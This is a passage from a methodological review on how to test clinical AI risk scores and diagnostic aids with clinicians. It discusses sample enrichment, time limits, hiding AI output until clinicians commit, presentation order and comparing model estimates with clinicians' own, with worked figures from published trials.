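where the likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. Suppose that ratio is 3. On a ward where 10% of patients have pneumonia, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. In a sample where half have it, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. A clinician who brings ward experience to the test and answers 25% will look far too cautious. One who has noticed how many patients in the sample are ill may answer 75% and look excellent, but the same habit would cause overdiagnosis at work. A model calibrated on the ward has the same problem, since 75% of the patients it scores at 25% will turn out to be ill.

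The effect on an alert is even larger. Suppose an alert goes off for 80% of patients with the condition and 20% of patients without it. For the last row of the table, suppose also that the benefit of one true alert equals the harm of two false alarms.

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% have pneumonia | 50% have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 80 | 400 |
| False alarms | 180 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 31% | 80% |
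| Net value, in false alarms avoided | −20 | +700 |

An alert that does slight harm on the ward can look very valuable in a test with a higher proportion of ill patients. Researchers can correct most of this distortion by measuring performance separately in patients with and without the condition, then weighting the two results by the condition's true rate on the ward. The correction is approximate because clinicians who see many ill patients may become quicker to judge that a patient has the condition. It may help to tell them the true rate beforehand and ask them to judge each patient as if on the ward.

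Researchers can also include extra hard cases in a sample, which leaves more room for advice to help. Mastrianni and colleagues used statistical models to find patients whose risk was borderline, then chose six for each treatment, three of whom had needed it. But recombining the results at the true rate won't give an estimate for ordinary patients unless the researchers also test ordinary patients and know how often borderline ones arrive.

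### Ways to limit the time

The research protocol *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* distinguishes a time constraint, which exists whenever a task has a deadline, from time pressure, which exists only if the deadline causes stress and people feel they have to cope with it.

The mildest way to apply time pressure is to ask clinicians to be quick, as McInerney and colleagues did. This doesn't cut off any answers, but a careful clinician may take twice as long as a hasty one. A visible timer that clinicians may overrun adds pressure without causing missing answers. With any method, researchers should record the time spent on the patient record and on the AI output separately. Recording adds little or no pressure by itself.

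A hard stop gives everyone the same maximum time and lets other researchers repeat the test exactly, but some answers will be blank or guessed. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, gave 109 final-year medical students and clinicians 3, 6 or 9 minutes per question to search the medical literature. Using several limits lets researchers see how performance changes with the time allowed, whereas the result from a single limit may depend on an arbitrary choice.

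A competing workload is closest to real practice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested pathology experts with a countdown, but they point out that clinical time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting. Researchers could give a clinician 20 records and one hour to divide among them. However, clinicians would probably spend longer on difficult patients, making it hard to separate the effects of time and difficulty. For a first test, a hard stop with recorded times is most practical.

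### Two minutes per vignette

In *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) set a strict two-minute limit. They randomly assigned 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital to read 16 vignettes with or without an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The vignettes came from real patients but included only the history and vital signs. The physicians wrote down up to three diagnoses for each and could not go back. By design, the AI's list included the correct diagnosis in only eight of the 16 cases.

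The list made almost no difference to overall accuracy. With it, 57.4% of answers included the correct diagnosis, compared with 56.3% without it. Physicians who had the list did better when it included the correct diagnosis (84.1% against 72.7%) and worse when it did not (30.7% against 38.6%). Both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, they would offset each other in a set of cases where the AI is wrong half the time. The same behaviour might have improved accuracy with an AI that was right more often.

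Choosing cases this way has another problem. The physicians without the list were also much less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong, although they never saw its answers, because those patients were harder to diagnose. A researcher who compared aided physicians' accuracy on the cases the AI got right and wrong would therefore blame the AI for errors that many physicians would have made anyway.

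In a second analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) found that 70.2% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the AI's list also appeared on it, compared with 55.1% for physicians who did not see it. So the list changed what physicians wrote even though it didn't change how often they were right. Most residents and attending physicians said they had thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns said they had turned to it soon after reading the vignette.

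All the physicians worked under the two-minute limit, so the trial can't show whether more time would have made them rely less on the list. The trial is also small, and its main statistical tests treated the 352 answers as independent although each physician gave 16 of them.

### Logic puzzles with and without a timer

To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers need to compare people with and without a timer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that did this with lay participants, who prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules. One medicine was best, another was acceptable and the rest were wrong. The AI gave a recommendation with a short explanation each time. It recommended the best medicine about 60% of the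 time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle, some gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and some got a random mixture of these three arrangements. Each puzzle had a 60-second timer that turned red when time ran out, but participants could continue. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as how often participants gave the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best.

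In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between timed and untimed. When advice came first, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants who started without a timer kept up the faster pace of their first timed block when they returned to an untimed one.

Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 316 people, each of whom had a timer either throughout or not at all. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people without the timer and the second is for people with it.

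| Arrangement | Over-reliance | Accuracy score | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 |
| Advice first | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 |
| Own answer first | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 |
| Random mixture | 50% → 44% | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 |

When the advice came first, over-reliance rose by 18 percentage points, and this time the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). Accuracy hardly fell, presumably because people who followed the AI quickly also accepted its good advice. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed the change. The over-reliance figure probably includes some coincidences, since a hurried person might have chosen the second-best medicine without any advice.

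The faster pace in the first experiment may have come partly from practice, because no group did all four blocks untimed. Switching the same people between timed and untimed work can hide the effect of the timer, so separate groups are safer. Separate groups require more participants, which is a serious drawback when the participants are physicians. The groups also need to be large enough to even out personal differences, since participants who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. In a group of five clinicians, one such person could produce most of the observed effect.

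### Medical experts under time pressure

The best comparison with medical experts comes from pathology. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown, after which the software restricted what the expert could do.

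The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI was wrong when shown a wrong AI estimate. Of these reversals, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without it. The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the experts' risk of being misled by a wrong AI estimate was higher than 7%. Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people don't always give the same answer when they estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart.

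Time pressure increased average reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it. Reversals were off from the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but this difference is weak evidence because there were only 19 reversals in each condition and they varied widely. Since every expert switched between timed and untimed work, the carry-over that Swaroop and colleagues observed could have made the countdown's effect look smaller than it was.

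Two other papers report on the same 28 experts, so they don't count as independent confirmation. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) adds that the lack of clinical background may have made the experts less diligent than at work. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where the AI's estimate resembled an expert's earlier mistake. Experts tended to follow the AI more closely in these cases, but the effect appeared weaker under time pressure.

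Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 trauma clinicians under a fixed time limit. Each of the 12 vignettes had a spoken report of about 90 seconds, and clinicians had to decide no later than 30 seconds after it ended. They made correct decisions more often when the display showed both recommendations and a summary of the patient's information than when they had no AI support. But the recommendations appeared only at the end of the report, and in 134 of the 408 decisions that should have included one, the clinician had already answered and moved on. Researchers need to log whether the output was on the screen before the clinician decided, or they may credit the AI with decisions it could not have influenced. Everyone had the same time limit, as in Harada and colleagues' trial, so the study can't show how the limit affected decisions.

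In both the pathology study and the second puzzle experiment, people under time pressure relied more on advice that was on the screen from the start. The evidence is less consistent when people judge first. Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cao and others in which cutting the time to reconsider an initial answer usually made people rely on the AI less, while cutting the time to study the problem had no consistent effect. A test therefore needs separate time limits for reading the record and for responding to the AI.

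### Checking the limit

Researchers can set a realistic time limit using software logs from the unit that will use the system. In the emergency departments that Iscoe and colleagues studied, review times varied too widely for one limit to represent them all. Researchers could test one group of clinicians at the unit's median review time and a separate group with more time. The length of the record matters as much as the number of minutes, because reviewing a short vignette in two minutes is easier than reviewing 26 reports on an unfamiliar patient in three.

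It is harder to tell whether the time limit changed how clinicians worked. In Mastrianni and colleagues' study, clinicians ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions, but they may have hurried to avoid it. In Harada and colleagues' study, physicians used a median of 103 seconds with the AI's list and 90 without it. They left about a fifth of the spaces for a third diagnosis blank, which could have been because they ran out of time or because they couldn't think of another diagnosis.

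The clearest way to check whether the time limit affects clinicians is to have them work without AI, some with the limit and some without, and compare the two groups. In the second puzzle experiment, the timer halved the time that people working alone spent on each puzzle and lowered their accuracy score from 0.66 to 0.51. The countdown had a much weaker effect on the pathologists working alone, raising their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points.

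A time limit short enough to impair people's unaided judgment also makes the AI look more useful. In the puzzle experiment, seeing the advice first improved the accuracy score by 0.11 without the timer and by 0.23 with it. A limit stricter than the time clinicians have on the ward could therefore exaggerate the benefit of an AI system, while one that is too generous could hide both the benefit and the over-reliance.

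## Hiding the AI output until the clinician has judged

If a clinician sees a risk score before she opens the record, researchers can't find out afterwards what she would have estimated without it. The score can pull her estimate towards it even if she distrusts it, which psychologists call anchoring. Researchers who want her unaided judgment therefore have to hide the score until she has committed to an estimate.

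### What to hide and for how long

| What to hide | Until when | What goes wrong if clinicians see it early |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | The software has locked the unaided estimate | The estimate drifts towards the score, and the two seem to agree |
| Explanation | The same moment, or after the clinician has responded to the score alone | It gives away the direction of the score, and nobody can separate its effect from the score's |
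| Outcome | The end of the study | Hindsight colours the judgment, and clinicians learn from case to case how far to trust the AI |
| Method behind each snippet | All ratings are in | Clinicians may grade the method's reputation instead of the snippet |
| Share of planted errors | The end of the session | Clinicians who expect errors in a quarter of cases go looking for them |

The score can leak in less obvious ways. A worklist sorted by risk shows roughly where each patient ranks. In a hospital that already uses the model, a nurse may mention in a note that an alert went off. If researchers include only patients whom the model flagged, clinicians soon work out that every score is high.

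Clinicians should know that the AI output may be wrong, as it may be on the ward, but not how often the researchers have planted errors in it. The researchers can disclose these errors after the session. Whoever marks the written answers should not know which clinicians had AI, in case they mark those clinicians' answers more generously.

Researchers can hide who gets a placebo in a drug trial, but they can't hide the presence of the AI from clinicians who see its risk score on the screen. Clinicians' enthusiasm or suspicion about AI will therefore affect any comparison between working with it and working without it.

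### Before and after within one case

1. The clinician reads the record within the time limit and enters an estimate.
2. The software locks the estimate and shows the score.
3. The clinician enters a second estimate.
4. The software shows the explanation, and the clinician enters a third.

This design shows how each judgment changed, including who abandoned a correct answer and on which case. It also needs fewer people. Suppose seeing the AI output leads clinicians to correct 15 of every 100 answers and change 5 from right to wrong, a net gain of 10 percentage points. About 155 pairs of answers would give an 80% chance of detecting that gain. This figure doesn't allow for answers from the same clinician resembling each other. Sessions take longer, since every case needs two or three answers.

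Comparing clinicians' judgments before and after they see the AI output overstates the AI's benefit if a second look alone would have improved them. Suppose clinicians are right in 60 of 100 cases at first, would be right in 64 after thinking again, and are right in 70 after seeing the output. The AI then accounts for only six of the 10 additional correct answers. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues has this weakness, because the physicians never reconsidered a question without the AI's answer. Researchers can measure the effect of a second look by picking some cases at random and asking for a second estimate with the same extra time but no AI output.

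Asking clinicians for an estimate first also changes the behaviour being tested. On a ward where the score appears as soon as the record opens, clinicians see it before they have committed to an estimate of their own.

### Separate groups

1. The researchers randomly assign clinicians to work with or without AI, balancing the groups for experience.
2. Both groups get the same records and the same total time.
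3. The AI group sees the output where and when it would appear on the ward.
4. The researchers compare the two groups' answers.

Comparing clinicians who see the AI output with clinicians who don't comes closest to showing what a hospital wants to know, which is whether clinicians do better with the system than without it. Each clinician judges a case only once, so they get no second look and have no first answer to defend. Researchers can also compare the groups only on cases where the AI was wrong, to measure how much harm its errors did on average.

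The price is the number of clinicians. To detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% with the same 80% chance, each group needs about 350 independent answers. Answers from one clinician are not independent, so researchers multiply that number by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of cases per clinician and $\rho$ is how strongly one clinician's answers resemble each other. With 20 cases each and a modest $\rho$ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. That comes to about 690 answers, or 35 clinicians per group.

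With fewer clinicians, the better doctors can easily end up in one group by chance. The design also can't show which clinicians changed their minds. If a doctor with AI gives the same wrong answer as the AI, she may have followed it or may already have been wrong. Gains on some cases can also cancel out harm on others, as may have happened in Harada and colleagues' trial.

### Crossover with a gap

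1. Each clinician judges half the records with AI and half without, with the split decided at random.
2. The clinician waits several weeks and gets no feedback.
3. The clinician judges the same records in a new order, with AI on those that lacked it before.
4. The researchers compare each clinician's two answers to the same record.

This design compares each clinician with themselves, yet the AI output can be on the screen from the start. It requires a second session, and some busy clinicians won't return for it.

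The gap has to be long enough for clinicians to forget the patients, which is difficult if one of them had a memorable illness. Clinicians may also remember what the AI drew attention to and look for it when they judge records without AI, which would make the AI look less useful than it is.

Balancing in the first step matters as much as the gap. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology study, the AI always came in the second session, so any improvement from practice would count in the AI's favour. Repeating a few records without AI in both sessions shows how often clinicians change their answers anyway.

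The before-and-after design is usually the practical choice for a hospital that can spare only eight or ten clinicians, provided that they judge some cases a second time without AI. If the real system will show its score before clinicians judge the case, a small separate group should also see the score first in the test.

### Human first or AI first

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) directly tested the order in which clinicians judge a case and see the AI output. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the figures here come from the December 2025 preprint. The study had 153 primary care physicians, who averaged six years in practice. Each looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions, with no information about the patients, and typed up to three diagnoses per photograph.

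An AI model suggested a diagnosis. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model would be correct about 9.5 times out of 12. They randomly assigned each physician to one of four displays: the diagnosis with the model's confidence and nothing else, a heat map of the areas that influenced the model, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the rationales. The researchers gave it the first model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked for reasons, so a rationale could be convincing without reflecting how the first model reached its diagnosis.

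The researchers also randomly assigned the order. In the human-first order, physicians answered alone, saw the AI output and answered again. In the AI-first order, they saw the output with the photograph, answered, and answered again with the output hidden. The second round was meant to equalize effort. But physicians in the AI-first order could still remember what the AI had suggested, so neither of their answers was an unaided judgment.

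In the human-first order, physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases before they saw the AI output. Seeing the output raised this accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. The next table compares the two orders after adjusting for differences between the physicians.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First answer: AI-first minus human-first | +22.6 | 15.4 to 29.7 |
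| Final answer: AI-first minus human-first | +2.0 | −5.0 to 9.1 |
| AI-first order: final answer minus first answer | +2.3 | −3.8 to 8.4 |

The result in the first row is expected, because only one group had seen the AI by then. The order made no clear difference to the final answers. The third row suggests that a second look adds little on this task, though these physicians had already had the AI's help. A group that judged twice without ever seeing the AI would have shown whether a second look helps on its own.

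The gains for each display also come from the human-first order. The last column shows how many more physicians Xu and colleagues classed as "deferential" when the AI output came first.

| Display | Gain in accuracy, percentage points | Extra deferential physicians with AI first, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | 25.8 | −0.2 (p = 0.98) |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 9.0 (p = 0.41) |
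| Heat map | 21.6 | 9.9 (p = 0.20) |
| Written rationale | 17.7 | 12.1 (p = 0.15) |

The physicians did best with no explanation, although the difference between that display and the written rationale could be due to chance. None of the increases in deference was statistically significant either.

### Were the physicians misled?

The accounts of this study seem to conflict. In an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians were "not tripped up by incorrect AI assistance". *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), agrees but adds that physicians became noticeably more deferential when they saw the AI first. The preprint's abstract goes further, claiming that putting the AI first "led to worse outcomes when the AI was incorrect for both groups" (physicians and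 lay people).

The reassuring finding comes from the human-first order. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy changed by between 0 and 2.1 percentage points, depending on the display, and none of these changes was significant. Nearly all of the AI's benefit came from the cases it got right. (The supplement describes one analysis as confirming that wrong advice lowered performance. The coefficient in question, −0.349, means only that the change in accuracy was 35 points less favourable with wrong advice than with right advice.)

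Supporting the abstract's claim about order would require physicians' accuracy in each order when the AI was wrong, but no table in the preprint reports it. The nearest evidence is the deference comparison, where the differences could be due to chance. The preprint therefore doesn't establish that seeing the AI's suggestion first hurt physicians' accuracy when the AI was wrong. It doesn't rule this out either, because each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions.

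The reassuring finding is also weaker than it seems, because the physicians' accuracy was already low on the photographs that the AI got wrong. If they were right 11.5% of the time on those photographs, 100 physicians would have had only about 29 correct answers that the AI could have changed to wrong ones. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have lowered the accuracy, even though the AI had influenced her.

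The measure of deference has a similar flaw. Xu and colleagues called physicians deferential if their final answers were wrong on every photograph that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of answering correctly on each of those photographs would still fit that definition about 74% of the time. A better measure would count how often physicians changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

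The lay participants had more accuracy to lose than the physicians. Xu and colleagues asked 623 people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole, and 69.7% of their answers were right without AI. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points with the plain diagnosis and by 21.1 points with the written rationale. Expertise may explain part of the difference between the two groups, but the lay participants also had only two answers to choose from, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer must have given up the right one.

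To separate the effect of expertise from that of the task, the researchers gave 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). This supports the idea that experience protects against deferring to the AI, but the definition of "deferential" makes weaker participants more likely to be classed that way whether or not they follow the AI.

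### The AI as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to use a customized GPT-4 system as a first or second opinion. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

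Physicians in the AI-second group first worked through the vignette with ordinary resources such as medical websites. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system, which gave its own analysis and compared it with theirs. Physicians in the AI-first group saw the system's analysis before answering and could ask for the comparison afterwards. Two graders scored each case out of 19 without knowing which group an answer came from or whether a physician or the AI had written it.

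| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| AI-second group, before seeing the AI | 75% |
| AI-second group, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| AI-first group | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI-first group's 3-point lead over the AI-second group could be due to chance (p = 0.22), and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. The AI-second group's rise from 75% to 82% is a before-and-after gain, so it includes the benefit of a second look, and the trial had no separate group without AI to measure that benefit. The comparison of 85% with 75% is between different physicians, but they may also have spent different amounts of time on their answers.

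On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). Because the AI scores 87% alone, the group that follows it more will tend to score higher. Everett and colleagues did not report results separately for cases where the AI was right and wrong, so the trial can't show which order protects better against the AI's mistakes.

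### The case against judging first

Some people object that committing to an answer makes clinicians defend it and dismiss good advice. The AI-first group's better final diagnoses and next steps fit that objection. So does a result from Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study, in which everyone answered before seeing the AI's output. In the 171 cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the physician kept the wrong answer 61 times. But the study had no AI-first group, so we can't tell from it whether physicians who saw the AI's output first would have accepted more of its good advice.

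The AI-second group's lower score in Everett and colleagues' trial has another possible explanation. The AI was instructed to analyse the vignette before considering the physician's answers, but it had already received them. In a sample of 29 AI-second cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 AI-first cases with the same vignettes, where the AI had received no answers, its analysis fully matched a comparable set of physicians' diagnoses only 3% of the time. The AI-second group may have scored lower because it got less independent advice rather than because it rejected good advice.

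In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw the AI output, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The unchanged scores aren't clear evidence of stubbornness, because 61 cases had full marks beforehand and could not have improved.

Xu and colleagues found no clear drop in final accuracy when people judged first, and in the alien puzzles people who answered first did slightly better than those who saw the advice first, with or without a timer. So the objection is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. It matters more for how a hospital should set up its software than for whether a test should ask for an unaided judgment, because without that judgment researchers can't tell whether a clinician followed the AI or already agreed with it.

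Researchers can make it easier for clinicians to change their minds by asking for a probability rather than a diagnosis, since a clinician can move from 40% to 55% without admitting a mistake. They can also tell clinicians that the second estimate should take account of any new information. Researchers should report how often clinicians rejected good advice as well as how often they accepted bad advice, because an order of presentation that reduces one may increase the other.

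### Checking that the blinding held

The software should withhold the output until the clinician has entered an unaided estimate, which is safer than relying on instructions, and its logs should confirm that this happened every time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six of the 70 physicians did not follow the procedure on every case. Some pasted in the vignette without their answers or failed to start a new conversation for the next patient. All six were in the AI-second group, which had the more complicated instructions. Their mistakes affected the result for time per case. The AI-first group was faster by 57 seconds with the six included, which could be due to chance, and by 92 seconds without them, which probably was not.

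Researchers can use the unaided answers to check whether the AI scores leaked. If they randomly assign cases to get a right or a wrong score, clinicians' first estimates should be equally accurate in both sets. If those estimates lean towards the score shown later, the clinicians have probably already seen it.

The AI may also need to be blinded to the clinician's estimate. An ordinary risk model never receives it, but a language model that writes explanations during the session might. The simplest protection is to generate all the output beforehand, which also ensures that every clinician sees the same output. Everett and colleagues' system sometimes gave different physicians different diagnoses for the same vignette.

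At the end of the session, researchers can ask clinicians which method they think produced each snippet. With three methods, random guessing would get about 20 of 60 right, and 30 correct guesses would suggest that clinicians could tell the methods apart. They may have recognised the style, or they may have assumed that the best snippets came from the researchers' own method, so it helps to ask for the reason behind each guess. Researchers should ask before they reveal any results.

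Clinicians should also say whether they recognised any of the patients, especially if the records come from their own hospital. Everett and colleagues excluded a 71st physician who had seen the same vignettes in an earlier study.

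## Comparing the risk score with the clinician's own estimate

Once the software has locked a clinician's unaided estimate, researchers can compare it with the risk score to see which was more accurate. A yes-or-no estimate contains much less information than a percentage, so researchers can conclude less from it.

### How to ask for the estimate

The question put to clinicians has to name the same outcome and time period that the model predicts. If the model predicts pneumonia within 48 hours and the clinician estimates the risk for the whole stay, some of the difference between the two estimates comes from the wording of the question.

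| Format | What it allows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Counting missed cases and false alarms | Clinicians draw the line in different places, and nobody can see where |
| Verbal levels, such as "somewhat likely" | The same counts at more than one cut-off, and a rough ranking | One doctor's "somewhat likely" is 20% and another's is 60% |
| Ranking the patients on a list | Checking whether the sickest patients come first | No probabilities, and no comparison between lists |
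| Percentage | All of the above, plus checking whether the estimates are too high or too low | Unfamiliar to many clinicians, who tend to round |

Asking clinicians for their estimate as a percentage is usually worth the few extra seconds. If they resist giving one, researchers can use verbal levels with a range printed beside each, such as "somewhat likely (20–50%)". Ranking patients by risk suits a doctor who already knows her 20 patients and has to decide whom to see first.

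### Right order, right size

Discrimination is the ability to give ill patients higher estimates than well ones. The AUROC measures it as the share of ill–well pairs in the right order (ties count as half). Calibration is the match between the estimates and how often the condition occurs. The Brier score is the average squared error,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

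where $p_i$ is the estimate for patient $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. Zero is perfect. In this invented example, a model and a doctor judge the same five patients.

| Patient | Pneumonia? | Model | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 80% | 90% |
| B | Yes | 40% | 80% |
| C | No | 60% | 70% |
| D | No | 30% | 60% |
| E | No | 10% | 50% |
| **AUROC** | | 0.83 | 1.00 |
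| **Cases expected (actual: 2)** | | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.17 | 0.23 |

There are six pairs of one ill and one well patient. The model ranks all but B and C correctly, while the doctor ranks all six pairs correctly. But the doctor's estimates are much too high. They add up to 3.5 cases of pneumonia when there were two, and her Brier score is hardly better than the 0.24 she would get by estimating 40% for everyone.

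Whether the doctor's estimates or the model's scores are better depends on the decision. If the hospital has two monitored beds, using the doctor's ranking gives them to the right patients. If it treats everyone with an estimated risk of 55% or above, her estimates lead to four treatments, two of them unnecessary. The model's scores lead to two treatments, one of them unnecessary, and leave patient B untreated.

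Checking calibration properly takes many more patients. Among 50 patients rated at 20%, about 10 should be ill, but chance could easily produce anything from 5 to 15. A study with 24 cases can do little more than compare the average estimate with the overall frequency, and enriching the sample distorts even that comparison. Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, note that earlier studies of admission models mostly reported discrimination and neglected calibration.

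A Brier score also needs a baseline, because rare outcomes produce low scores almost automatically. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* presents a Brier score of 0.086 over 33 outcomes as a sign of strong calibration. Based on the frequencies in the paper, predicting each outcome's overall frequency for every patient would score about 0.14. The model clearly does better, but the improvement reflects discrimination as well as calibration.

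### What a match rate leaves out

Some studies, including the intensive care study with four clinicians, examine whether the score matches the clinician's intuition. Suppose a clinician and a model each give a yes-or-no answer for 100 patients.

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both right | 70 |
| Both wrong | 10 |
| Only the model right | 12 |
| Only the clinician right | 8 |

The clinician and the model agree on 80 of 100 patients. Working alone, the clinician is right about 78 patients and the model about 82. How the score affects her accuracy depends entirely on the 20 patients on whom they disagree. If she could always tell who was right, she would be right about 90 patients, and if she always chose wrongly, she would be right about 70. The match rate doesn't show where in that range she would fall.

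A much worse model could have the same match rate. Suppose the model were right in only 3 of the 20 disagreements and the clinician in the other 17. The two would still match on 80 patients, but a clinician who always deferred to the model would drop from 87 right answers to 73.

Agreement is also dangerous for the 10 patients about whom the clinician and the score are both wrong, because the clinician may take the score as a second opinion and stop looking. Both are wrong in one in eight of the cases where they agree. Shared mistakes are likely when both rely on the same record. For example, an X-ray report that favours fluid overload can lead both the clinician and the model to underestimate the chance of pneumonia.

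Real estimates show the same problem. In *Predicting intensive care unit length of stay*, 65 physicians and a software program predicted how long patients would remain in intensive care. The correlation with the actual length of stay was 0.34 for the physicians and 0.36 for the software, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The two sets of predictions correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.46, than either did with the actual length of stay.

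Researchers should therefore report all four counts, which they can do only if they have the clinician's unaided estimate.

### Nurses at emergency triage

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison. At six emergency departments in New York, nurses had to record in the triage software whether they expected each patient to be admitted. In September and October 2024, 574 nurses made predictions, and the researchers analysed 46,912 visits. The machine learning model was trained on about 1.8 million past visits, using vital signs, medical history and the text of triage notes.

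| | Nurses | Model, flagging at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted patients flagged (sensitivity) | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Other patients not flagged (specificity) | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| Flagged patients who were admitted | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| All predictions that were right (accuracy) | 81.6% | 85.4% |

The model did better on every measure. It flagged about 670 fewer patients than the nurses but found about 540 more of those who were admitted. Accuracy is the least useful row, because only 19% of the patients were admitted. Predicting that everyone would go home would have been right 80.6% of the time, only one percentage point below the nurses' accuracy.

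Nurses did worse in routine work. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* (Armstrong, Kanter-Eivin and colleagues, 2025) examined 134,891 predictions by nurses at a community hospital in Ontario between 2019 and 2024 of whether patients would need admission. The hospital had added the question to its triage screen to help plan care, not for a study. The nurses' accuracy was 85.8%, slightly below the 86.3% they would have achieved by predicting that no one would need admission. They flagged only 36.6% of the patients who needed admission, a group that included people who returned and were admitted within 30 days.

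The gap between 64.8% and 36.6% has several possible causes, since the Ontario study had no model and the hospitals differ. Clinicians may also try harder when researchers are watching. In Ontario, sensitivity peaked at 53% in April 2019, soon after the question appeared, and later settled at a lower level. The nurses received no feedback, and their answers had no immediate effect on care in the emergency department. A short, well-advertised test may therefore overstate how well clinicians estimate risk on an ordinary day.

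Sensitivity also varied between individual nurses, ranging from 0 to 100% among those with at least 50 predictions. Comparing a model with nurses as a group hides this variation, and a study with four or five clinicians could find that either the model or the clinicians did better, depending on who volunteered.

### Deterioration on general wards

*Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness* (Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's predictions with those of staff treating the patients. On weekdays over four months in 2019, a research assistant at a Toronto hospital asked nurses, residents and attending physicians which of their current patients were likely to die or need intensive care during the stay. The hospital had no active warning system that could have influenced their answers. The researchers collected 3,374 predictions covering 960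 admissions, 61 of which ended in death or included a transfer to intensive care.

To compare the two, the researchers repeatedly drew one clinician's prediction per admission and took the model's highest score from the previous 48 hours. The approximate counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Who expected death or intensive care? | Patients | Died or went to intensive care |
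|---|---|---|
| Clinician and model | 11 | 7 (60.0%) |
| Model only | 24 | 8 (34.8%) |
| Clinician only | 53 | 14 (26.5%) |
| Neither | 872 | 32 (3.7%) |

The clinicians and the model agreed on 92% of patients, but nearly all of these were patients neither expected to deteriorate. If each had flagged the same number of patients as they did, but at random, they would have agreed on about 90%. Of the 88 patients flagged by at least one of them, both flagged 11. About half of all deaths and transfers occurred among patients neither had flagged. A high match rate would have been most misleading for these patients, because it counts a patient both missed as agreement.

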